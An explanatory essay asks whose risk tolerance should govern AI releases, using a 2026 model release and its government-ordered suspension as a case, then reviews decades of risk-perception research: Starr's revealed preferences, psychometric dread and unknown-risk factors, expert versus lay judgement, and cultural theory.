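# Whose risk tolerance should govern AI deployment: what research on risk perception shows

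## What is being decided when an AI risk is called acceptable?

Risk tolerance is the most risk that a person, company or society will accept for a given benefit. People apply their own tolerance when they drive or take a medicine. A company that releases a powerful AI system decides how much risk to accept on behalf of others, because the system could harm people who never use it and had no part in the decision. Members of the public, specialists and developers disagree about how much of this risk is acceptable.

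Psychologists and anthropologists have studied such disagreements for about half a century, over technologies such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines. Two traditions dominate. In the psychometric paradigm, researchers ask people to rate hazards on numerical scales to find which qualities make a hazard seem risky. According to the cultural theory of risk, people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. Both traditions try to explain why people judge risks as they do, but whose judgement should set the limits for AI is partly a question of ethics and politics. That question arises every time a developer decides whether to release a new model.

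### One release

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), to the general public. In April the company had given an earlier model of the same class only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and critical software, because such models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from thinking that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

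The company said new safeguards made the difference. Separate AI systems screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and copying the model's abilities, and send those requests to a weaker model. The company released Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards lifted, only to selected partners. It kept this split in November, when it opened Fable to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

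Many people stood to gain. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 finished a software migration in a day that would have taken a team more than two months by hand, and Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Anthropic gained as well. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and it had filed for a stock-market listing.

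The people in danger were a much larger and vaguer group, made up of anyone, customer or not, who depends on a computer system that a misused model could help to attack. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that frontier companies sell their services globally, so the harm may occur anywhere. Anthropic did not claim to have removed the danger. It thought it was probably impossible to rule out every general method of getting round the safeguards, and aimed to make such methods take enough time and resources that they could be caught.

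Anthropic made the decision after the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had probed the safeguards. Three days later the US government in effect reversed it, ordering the company on national security grounds to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass it had reviewed turned up only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. Access returned about two weeks later, with a promise that federal authorities could test future models before release.

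The government's letter gave no specifics, so only one side of the argument is public in any detail. Even so, the argument involved two separate disputes, over how much the bypass would help an attacker and how much leakage is too much for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Tests can answer only the first question.

Developers today mostly set such limits themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify the safeguards required for particular model capabilities or risks. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as voluntary, and under it the company makes its own argument about whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Developers write these policies within a growing body of law, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53.

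### The basic terms

A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It can be wrong, and evidence can correct it. A risk tolerance is the most risk someone will accept, and it depends on the benefit. A driver may take an icy road to reach a hospital but not to buy a newspaper, even if the estimated risk is the same.

Risk attitude is narrower than risk tolerance. It is how much weight someone gives to bad outcomes when the probabilities and values of the outcomes are held fixed. Suppose one policy will certainly save 100 lives, while another has an even chance of saving 300 and an even chance of saving none. The gamble saves 150 lives on average. Two people can agree on all of this, and that every life counts the same, and still choose differently because one of them gives extra weight to the outcome in which nobody is saved. Philosophers and economists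 have formal theories of such choices. A person's risk tolerance depends on their risk attitude, but also on the size of the benefit and their views about fairness, so two people with the same attitude can have very different tolerances.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, beyond which a system may not be deployed. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give an illustrative threshold of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration has required that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

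Frontier developers usually set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger safeguards or stop deployment. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The main appeal of capability thresholds is that abilities are easier to test than risks. But a capability threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold, and it leaves out much of what determines the risk, such as how many people would want to misuse the model, whether they could get access to it, and how well society has prepared.

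Researchers use "risk tolerance" and "risk threshold" inconsistently. Some writers treat them as synonyms, while Campos and colleagues keep "tolerance" for the total risk that society will accept from AI. Willingness to accept risk is also distinct from a written limit, since every company that deploys a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it states one. In scoring one developer's framework, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance and criticises phrases such as an "acceptable" level of risk as vague and discretionary.

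### What people disagree about

The most obvious possibility is that Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how likely a bypass was to lead to a real attack. Judging that risk depends as much on the choice of comparison as on the evidence. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that its safeguards reduced its risks to the level of models already on the market. This comparison measures how much risk the release adds, but not how much already existed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk can rise unnoticed if each developer measures itself against a shifting baseline of this kind.

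Judging severity is partly a matter of counting, but someone has to decide what to count. Anthropic's policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A person whose medical records end up for sale might call that catastrophic too. Koessler and colleagues mention harder questions, such as how much weight to give future generations or the environment.

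People also differ over the size of the benefit, which depends on what would happen otherwise as well as on how much they like the product. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Someone who accepts this sees a larger benefit in continuing than someone who thinks that rivals would pause too, or that governments could make them. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, this argument means the company can now report that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and proceed anyway. "Acceptable" then describes the best option open to one company, even though that company may still consider the resulting world unacceptable.

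Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears the harm. Two AI releases can carry the same expected number of deaths while one endangers paying users and the other endangers strangers. Regulators in other fields already take this into account. For instance, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are particularly vulnerable. Frontier AI developers would struggle to apply a similar rule because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, it can be unclear in advance which groups a general-purpose system will affect.

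Whether people consent to a risk is a separate issue from how the risk is distributed. A mountaineer and a villager living below a dam may face the same chance of death, but most people would want a better justification for the villager's risk. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected among the possible grounds for accepting a risk. A Fable subscriber has arguably given some consent, but the patients of a hospital that an attacker shuts down have not, and no company could ask everyone on earth. The usual substitutes are public consultation and decisions by elected governments, and people disagree about how far either can replace consent.

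Finally, people disagree about whether they can trust those who manage the risk. Koessler and colleagues write that companies have strong reasons to find a risk acceptable after the event, and that a fixed limit would give them a further reason to produce low estimates. A company about to sell shares is unlikely to judge its own risks neutrally. Companies can also distrust the government, as when Anthropic complained that it had acted without a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Trust is hard to classify because it affects both the estimate of a risk and the tolerance for it. A person who distrusts the managers will probably raise the estimate, since careless managers make accidents more likely, and may also tolerate less risk, because they feel such people shouldn't be running it at all.

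### Three people and one release

Evidence can settle some disputes about acceptable risk but not others, as a simple case shows. Three people consider the same AI release. They expect the same benefit from it and have the same disaster in mind.

| Person | Estimated chance of disaster per year | Highest chance tolerated per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Release |
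| B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Do not release |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Do not release |

A's estimate of the risk is a tenth of A's limit, while B's estimate is ten times B's limit and C's is a hundred times C's limit. B and C would therefore both oppose the release in a vote or an opinion poll, but for different reasons. B has the same limit as A, 1 in 1,000, so good evidence for A's lower estimate would persuade B to approve the release. C already accepts A's estimate of 1 in 10,000, so another study confirming it would not change C's position.

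C's verdict could change if engineers made the system a hundred times safer or if someone persuaded C to accept more risk for this benefit. If neither happens, A and C need a way to decide together while they still disagree, such as a vote, a bargain or a regulator whose authority both accept.

Even B may be slow to revise the estimate. Suppose the system runs for ten years without a disaster. The chance of this is 99.9% on A's estimate and about 90% on B's, so the clean record is little evidence for one estimate over the other. After a century the figures are 99% and 37%. A clean record would become really surprising on B's estimate only after about 300 years, when its chance falls to about 5%. No AI system stays on the market that long, so evidence that might change B's mind has to come from safety tests, near misses and models of how an attack would unfold. Koessler and colleagues regard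 estimates based on such evidence and on expert judgement as less reliable than those based on past incidents, of which AI has few.

Real people's views are also less clear-cut than those of A, B and C. Someone who talks like C may be relying on a factual belief, for example that the company hides its failures, and evidence about that could matter a good deal. People can also reconsider their tolerance when they see the risk added up over time. A's limit of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to nearly 5% over fifty years, while C's comes to about 1 in 20,000 over the same period. A might reconsider after seeing this, even though the system hasn't changed.

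### Why a scientific finding cannot set the limit

A finding about risk is an estimate of how likely a harm is if a company takes a particular action. Concluding that the company may take that action requires two further judgments that no measurement of the model establishes: that the benefit is worth the harm, and that some people may impose that harm on others.

Anthropic tuned Fable's safeguards to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless questions, including some from working scientists. Testers could in principle measure how many harmless questions the safeguards block for each dangerous one they stop, but not how many blocked scientists one prevented attack is worth. Koessler and colleagues find the same trade-off in every risk threshold, since a strict limit will stop some safe systems and a loose one will let some dangerous systems through. Whoever sets the limit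 has to decide which mistake is worse, how to weigh harms against benefits, and how much the cost of precautions should count.

Regulators outside AI publish exact numbers for acceptable risk, but they get them by reusing earlier choices in new cases. Koessler and colleagues found three main methods. Some regulators use the level of risk that people already accept in activities such as driving. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. A few, notably in shipping, have done systematic cost-benefit analysis, but even the shipping regulators took their ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, using company revenue to measure benefit.

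A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the yearly likelihood regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. This range makes it hard to believe that regulators are all measuring the same scientific quantity. Some of it surely reflects differences in benefits and in the cost of precautions, however, so it doesn't prove that regulators disagree about values by a factor of 100,000.

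Scientific evidence is still very useful for deciding whether an AI risk is acceptable. It can show that a system exceeds a limit everyone agrees on, or that a person who refuses one risk routinely accepts a larger one for a smaller benefit.

### The public, specialists and developers

Research on these disputes usually compares groups, and the three that matter for AI are the public, specialists and developers. These groups overlap. An engineer at Anthropic is a specialist who works for a developer, and also a member of the public whose bank account an attacker could empty. When the US government cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, its order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. In this research, lay people are those without specialist knowledge of the technology in question, so an expert on software security is a lay person when the subject is viruses that infect humans.

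Views also differ within each group. The public includes both heavy users of AI and people who have never touched it. Specialists who sign the same paper can disagree, and the one by Ziosi and colleagues carries a notice that its authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Some developers plan to stop at a capability threshold, while others plan to add safeguards and continue. A survey finding that developers accept more risk than the public compares averages, so some of the developers' own employees may still reason like C, and many of their customers like A.

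## Why do lay people and specialists judge the same technology differently?

Research on this question grew out of work by the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who tried in 1969 to infer how much risk society accepts by using accident records and economic data instead of asking people. He assumed that people had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so their past behaviour would show which trade-offs they consider fair. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences. Starr hoped it could guide national decisions about large new technologies.

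He compared the death rates of activities with their benefits in dollars per person. The risk that people accept seemed to grow with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times as much risk from an activity worth twice as much. People also seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. If that ratio were right, it would imply very strict limits for any technology that endangers people who never chose to use it.

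Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and did not find his cube law. Part of Starr's evidence was that more dangerous mining jobs paid more. Because miners would earn a wage even for safe work, Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, and risk then rose in direct proportion to the remaining pay. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary hazards, it was about the sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 64, but that curve was fitted to only three data points. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them.

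Starr's measure of benefit was just as fragile. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries instead would give only about $100. They didn't claim either number was correct, and they acknowledged that people citing Starr often dropped his caveats.

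The method would have had problems even with better data. Records show how many people died, but people choose based on how dangerous they believe something is, often with poor information. Their choices also have many causes. Starr noticed that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, but real disposable income rose about fourfold while car use rose about sevenfold, so many people may just have become able to afford a car.

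### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues directly asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, ranging from nuclear power and handguns to swimming and food colouring. Researchers call such answers expressed preferences. Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated the study with nearly the same wording and described the procedure in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

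Some participants judged only risks and others only benefits. Those judging risks considered the chance of dying for everyone affected, not just users. The risks of electricity, for instance, included those to coal miners. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Those judging benefits scored items the same way, considering jobs, money, enjoyment and welfare.

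Every participant then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. Those who thought a risk was too high wrote down how many times safer the activity would have to become. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this number to get the acceptable risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber ran the study in 2013, motor vehicles had a risk score of 50 and participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable score of about 6.3. These scores are only relative, so they can show that people want cars to be much safer, but not how many deaths a year they would accept.

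In the 1978 study, about half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. This undermines Starr's central assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with. They may live with a risk because they have no better option or had no say in it.

The participants agreed with Starr that a larger benefit justifies more risk. Perceived risk and perceived benefit had little relationship across the 30 items, but acceptable risk rose with benefit, with a correlation of 0.31 or 0.42 depending on which group had set the acceptable level. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) This evidence is modest, and it came from a group that the researchers described as generally liberal and environmentally minded.

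### From nine ratings to a map

The participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much personal skill can prevent it, how new it is, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

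These scales overlap a good deal, since people tend to rate voluntary risks as controllable and familiar too. Factor analysis is a statistical method for replacing many overlapping measures with a few. The version that Fox-Glassman and Weber used works like this:

1. Average everyone's ratings, which gives a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Hazards that seemed poorly understood by the people exposed also seemed poorly understood by science (0.85), and dreaded hazards seemed more likely to be fatal (0.75). Dread had little to do with how well the people exposed understood the risk (−0.19).
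3. Rescale each column to have the same average and spread, and call the results *z₁* to *z₉*. Then look for the weighted sum *w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉* that varies most from hazard to hazard, requiring the squared weights to add up to 1 so that large weights cannot win by size alone. This sum is the first factor. The second factor is the sum that varies most while having no correlation with the first.
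4. Correlate each original scale with each factor. These correlations, called loadings, show what the factor consists of. The average of the nine squared loadings is the share of the total variation that the factor captures.
5. Calculate every hazard's score on both factors and plot the hazards as points on a map.

In the 2013 data, the first factor explained 47% of the variation and the second 37%. A third would have added only 6%. The researchers called the first factor "unknown risk" because its highest loadings were for whether a risk was poorly understood by the people exposed (0.98), new (0.88), poorly understood by science (0.85) and delayed (0.83). They called the second "dread" because it consisted mainly of dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and catastrophic potential (0.85).

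The names and the list of scales both reflect the researchers' interpretation. A quality they didn't think to include cannot appear on the map, and one they included may look more important than it is. In an open-ended survey about industrial facilities, respondents did not bring up concern for future generations on their own, although people readily rate that concern when a questionnaire raises it.

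In the original 1978 map, dread and catastrophic potential fell mostly under the first factor, along with novelty and ignorance, while the second factor largely reflected whether mishaps were fatal. The now standard version came from later studies that used many more hazards and 18 qualities. Slovic presented it to a wide scientific readership in *Perception of risk* (1987). Here, dread covers hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary, and whose harms and benefits are shared unfairly. Unknown risk covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood.

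Dread predicted public attitudes better than voluntariness did. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Voluntariness, which Starr had considered decisive, had almost no correlation with perceived risk in 1978 (0.08). It may still affect what people accept, but so do familiarity, fairness, control and the potential for catastrophe.

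These correlations all compare hazards using answers averaged across many people, so they are much weaker evidence about individuals. Slovic and colleagues used ratings from 95 lay people to test, for each hazard, whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Between 30 averaged hazards | Between people, mean for one hazard | Between people, nuclear power |
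|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Desire for lower risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that another can account for. By this measure, dread accounts for 46% of the differences between hazards when ratings are averaged across people, but only about 4% of the differences between people judging a typical hazard. Averaging removes individual quirks and careless answers, so the pattern looks much tidier than it is in any one person's mind.

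Some of the drop is a statistical artefact. A single person's rating is noisy, people use number scales differently, and if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why they disagree about it. Another team avoided the last problem by recruiting 367 people with very different opinions, including members of the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and nuclear engineers, and found many of the same relationships. Even so, the map is much better at explaining why nuclear power seems riskier than bicycles than why one neighbour fears the local reactor and another doesn't. The cultural theory of risk is an attempt to explain that second kind of difference by people's worldviews.

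### Small accidents with large consequences

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died at the time, and analysts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and much higher building costs. Analysts had proposed measuring an accident's harm to society by raising the number of deaths to some power, so that one large accident would count for more than many small ones. Such a formula could not have predicted the reaction to Three Mile Island, because it gives a harm of zero for any accident with no deaths.

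Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat an accident as a signal of what may happen next. They tested this by asking 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents, including a bus that skidded on ice, killing 27 people, and a reactor accident that killed one worker and released radiation only inside the plant. The number of deaths predicted how much suffering the women thought an accident caused, but not how worried they would be or how much effort they wanted to put into preventing a repeat. Those answers depended on whether the accident revealed something new about the danger. For example, a faulty steering system in a new car reveals much more about other cars of that model than a bus skidding on ice reveals about other buses.

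In a second study, 78 students rated how strongly an accident with one or two deaths would serve as a warning for each of 30 hazards. This signal value correlated with the hazard's dread score (0.58) and its unknown score (0.71), and more strongly with the two combined (0.92). These correlations again use each hazard's average ratings, and the students were imagining their reactions. But the result fits what happened after Three Mile Island, and it helps explain the role of the unknown dimension. When people think nobody understands a technology well, a minor failure can persuade them that the whole technology is more dangerous than they had believed.

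Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why risks that technical experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and serious economic damage. In their framework, news of a hazard passes through journalists, officials, campaigners and ordinary conversation, and each can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. The public reaction then has its own consequences, such as new rules, lost sales or distrust of an industry. The framework is meant for organising research and doesn't by itself predict which hazards will come to seem larger.

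*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a comparison of two American newspapers with national death statistics, which provides some evidence on one part of the process. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Lay people also overestimated accidents relative to disease, thinking the two killed about equally many people. Their estimates correlated at 0.85 or more with the number of deaths the papers reported, even after allowing for the true death rates.

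One explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Errors in these judgments correlate with news coverage, but editors also print what their readers already care about, so the correlation doesn't prove that the coverage caused the errors. Scientists can also generate publicity. In the 1970s, biologists warned the public about hypothetical dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. People first praised them for their responsibility, but then the debate grew heated, the most frightening scenarios got the most attention, and leading researchers came to regret raising the matter.

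### Specialists and the death statistics

The best-known comparison of lay people with specialists used the same 30 activities. In Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Rating the Risks* (1979), three lay groups and a group of experts put them in order of risk. Some of the rankings, where 1 is the riskiest, were:

| Activity | League of Women Voters | Students | Business and professional club | Experts |
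|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the activities. The experts' risk scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores followed the estimates only moderately, because they also considered other factors when judging "risk", such as the potential for catastrophe. Ignorance of the death toll was not the main reason for the difference, since lay people who estimated the number of deaths gave figures fairly close to the technical ones.

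On this reading, the two sides were partly answering different questions, so more statistics would not make them agree. That seems right but incomplete, as the experts may simply have followed the instruction, given to everyone, to consider the risk of dying.

In the case of nuclear power, lay people and specialists also disagreed about facts. When the researchers asked lay people how many deaths nuclear power would cause if next year were disastrous, almost 40% expected more than 10,000, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The main official study of reactor safety estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of two million to one against it in any year. Lay people's beliefs about disasters accounted for much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. Better evidence could in principle narrow such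 a gap, but the evidence at the time was weak. An official review of the reactor study concluded that it had understated the uncertainty in its estimates and that nobody could tell by how much.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the expert group had only 15 members, from mixed backgrounds, as Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) noted in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*. Few can have had specialist knowledge of all 30 activities, which included surgery, skiing and pesticides. On most items they were lay people, though probably well-informed ones.

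In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. The later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect how people judge risk. If the specialists in a study are mostly older men and the lay people mostly students, for example, the gap between them may have nothing to do with training. Wright and colleagues then compared insurance underwriters with university students, and both groups did quite well at ranking potentially lethal events by likelihood.

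A gap may still exist despite this criticism, and in narrower fields some gaps are large. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found big differences between toxicologists and lay people over chemical risks. But the toxicologists also differed among themselves depending on whether they worked in industry, universities or government, and they were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people, a central question in their field. "The expert view" of a chemical therefore depends partly on which experts someone asks, though the survey cannot show whether employers shape their scientists' opinions or scientists choose employers who share them.

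Specialists also become overconfident when they run out of data and have to rely on judgement. *Facts vs. Fears* gives two examples. Researchers asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. In another study, experienced car mechanics saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with several major causes missing. The mechanics largely overlooked the missing causes, putting only about 22% of failures under "other" when they should have put about 44% there.

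### When a good feeling makes a technology seem safe

Riskier technologies often have greater benefits, since few people would put up with a dangerous technology that did nothing for them. Yet people often believe that the riskier a technology is, the less benefit it has. In 1994, Slovic and a colleague linked this pattern to how people feel about a technology overall. They and others explained it by the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from one general good or bad feeling.

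In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues, including Slovic, found that people's tendency to see riskier technologies as less beneficial grew stronger when they had less time to analyse. Information about either risk or benefit alone also changed people's judgement of the other.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. For each technology, they then read a short text that presented either its risk or its benefit as high or low, and rated both again. One text presented the benefit of natural gas as low because it cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration.

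People who read that a technology's risk was high lowered their estimate of its benefit, and people who read that the risk was low raised their estimate. Reading that the benefit was high made the technology seem safer, but reading that the benefit was low did not make the technology seem riskier.

The experiment shows that information about a technology's risks changes beliefs about its benefits, and vice versa, but it does not show that feelings cause the change. Efendic and colleagues point out that more deliberate reasoning could produce the same result. Someone might infer, for example, that a very useful technology has attracted more investment in safety.

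Whatever its cause, this effect makes it harder to separate a risk estimate from a risk tolerance. How much risk people tolerate depends on the benefit they expect, so a person who dislikes a technology may both estimate its risk as higher and tolerate less of it. A developer enthusiastic about its product could err the other way, estimating the risk too low and tolerating too much. In both cases, one attitude produces what look like two independent reasons for the same conclusion.

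### Repeating the 1978 study

Fox-Glassman and Weber collected usable judgements of the same 30 activities from 75 people online in August 2013. This group was more varied than the League of Women Voters sample. The ranking of perceived risks had hardly changed in 35 years (a correlation of 0.83), and the ranking of benefits had changed even less (0.91). Two factors again summarised the nine scales. Dread now accounted for more of the variation than before and included control and voluntariness, as it had in the studies of the 1980s.

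People in the later sample judged 66% of risks acceptable, up from 40% in the earlier one, and wanted 26% reduced, down from 50%. Some of these risks had fallen. Smoking rates had almost halved since 1978, and the rate of gun deaths had dropped by about a third from its 1975 peak. But the two samples were made up of different kinds of people, so nobody can say how much of the change reflects a new attitude.

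The 1978 findings about acceptable risk did not hold up. People had wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered larger and had accepted more risk from more beneficial activities, but neither relationship was statistically significant in 2013. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average participants wanted almost no reduction. They also wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer while leaving smoking roughly as it was, which is hard to make sense of and suggests that the question did not measure risk tolerance very well.

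Perceived risk rose with dread but, unexpectedly, fell as the unknown-risk score rose, because many of the activities that people considered most dangerous, such as smoking and driving, were familiar. People therefore don't necessarily fear whatever is new. In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it ranked only tenth out of 30 on unknown risk, although people still dreaded it.

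Recruiting more people does not fix the small sample size in studies of this kind. When researchers average the answers before comparing hazards, each hazard counts as one observation. In a review published with Chambers (2022), *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, the psychologist Toby Wise raised this problem with a plan for another replication. He calculated that with the plan's 14 hazards, the researchers could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.68 or more, however many people took part.

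Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed 382 people about 24 hazards, nine of them added to reflect current concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Every participant rated both risks and benefits, so the researchers could analyze individual ratings as well as averages. Dread and unknown risk appeared again in the averaged ratings, even with the new hazards. Individual ratings supported these factors only modestly, which fits the much earlier finding about averaging. Individuals showed a very strong tendency to rate risky things as less beneficial. Researchers who looked only at averages in 1978 and 2013 found almost no such relationship.

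### Where AI falls on the map

Neither the original list of 30 hazards nor the 2013 repeat included AI, so its position here is inferred from its features. Different uses of AI probably belong in different positions, as the examples below suggest.

| Hazard | Dread | Unknown risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Highest of the 30 hazards | Tenth of 30 | Measured in 2013 |
| Commercial aviation | Second highest | Low | Measured in 2013 |
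| Food preservatives | About average | High | Measured in 2013 |
| AI that helps someone attack computer systems or make a weapon | Probably high | Probably high | Inferred |
| AI as an everyday writing assistant | Probably low | Probably moderate or high | Inferred |

Misuse of AI probably ranks high on dread. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have chosen the risk and could do little themselves to avoid it. One attack could harm many people, while much of AI's benefit goes to the developer and its customers. It is less clear whether people would see the harm as fatal, because misuse ranges from biological attacks to the theft of medical records, which usually kills no one. By contrast, someone who uses AI to draft letters chooses to do so, can check the result and can stop at any time.

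AI's position on the unknown-risk dimension is harder to guess. The most capable models are new, with few past incidents from which to estimate their dangers, but hundreds of millions of people use AI and may feel that they understand it. Familiarity could lower its unknown-risk rating, as seems to have happened with nuclear power. To measure any of this directly, researchers would need to ask people to rate particular uses of AI on the same scales as the older hazards.

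If people see AI misuse as dreadful and poorly understood, a minor failure could have very high signal value. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor may be an example, although the government's reasons are not public.

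## Do people's worldviews decide which risks they fear?

The cultural theory of risk tries to explain why people who live near the same reactor disagree about how dangerous it is. It comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that disputes about danger are part of a larger dispute about how society should be organised.

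### Grid and group

Douglas and Wildavsky classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another and act together rather than relying on themselves. "Grid" is how much fixed roles and ranks, based on things like sex, age, family or office, determine what a person may do. An army regiment is high on both, while traders competing in an open market are low on both. Each combination has a matching worldview.

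| Worldview | Grid | Group | Typical attitude to hazards | Likely attitude to AI (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | Strong | Fears disorder and deviance, trusts technologies that the authorities approve | Accepts AI under official control, fears its use by criminals and outsiders |
| Egalitarian | Low | Strong | Fears pollution, nuclear power and other products of big industry | Fears that AI will discriminate or concentrate wealth and power |
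| Individualist | Low | Weak | Dismisses most hazards of business, fears government interference | Dismisses most AI risks, fears heavy regulation |
| Fatalist | High | Weak | Thinks precautions are futile | Expects to have no influence over AI, however dangerous it is |

The theory's first claim is that beliefs about danger help hold a way of life together, because people who think a forbidden act endangers everyone have a strong reason to condemn it. Its second claim is that individuals notice the dangers that support their own way of life and overlook those that would discredit it.

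In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the law professor Dan Kahan explains the theory's main example, environmental damage. Individualists doubt the damage because accepting it would justify restrictions on business. Hierarchists doubt it because it implies that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians already blame industry for unjust inequality, so they readily believe that it is dangerous too.

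The theory's predictions are less clear for AI than for pollution. An egalitarian could fear AI for enriching a few companies or welcome it for giving poor people cheap legal advice. An individualist could admire the companies but fear government surveillance that uses AI. The theory can fit almost any survey result if researchers choose the interpretation afterwards, so a fair test needs predictions made in advance.

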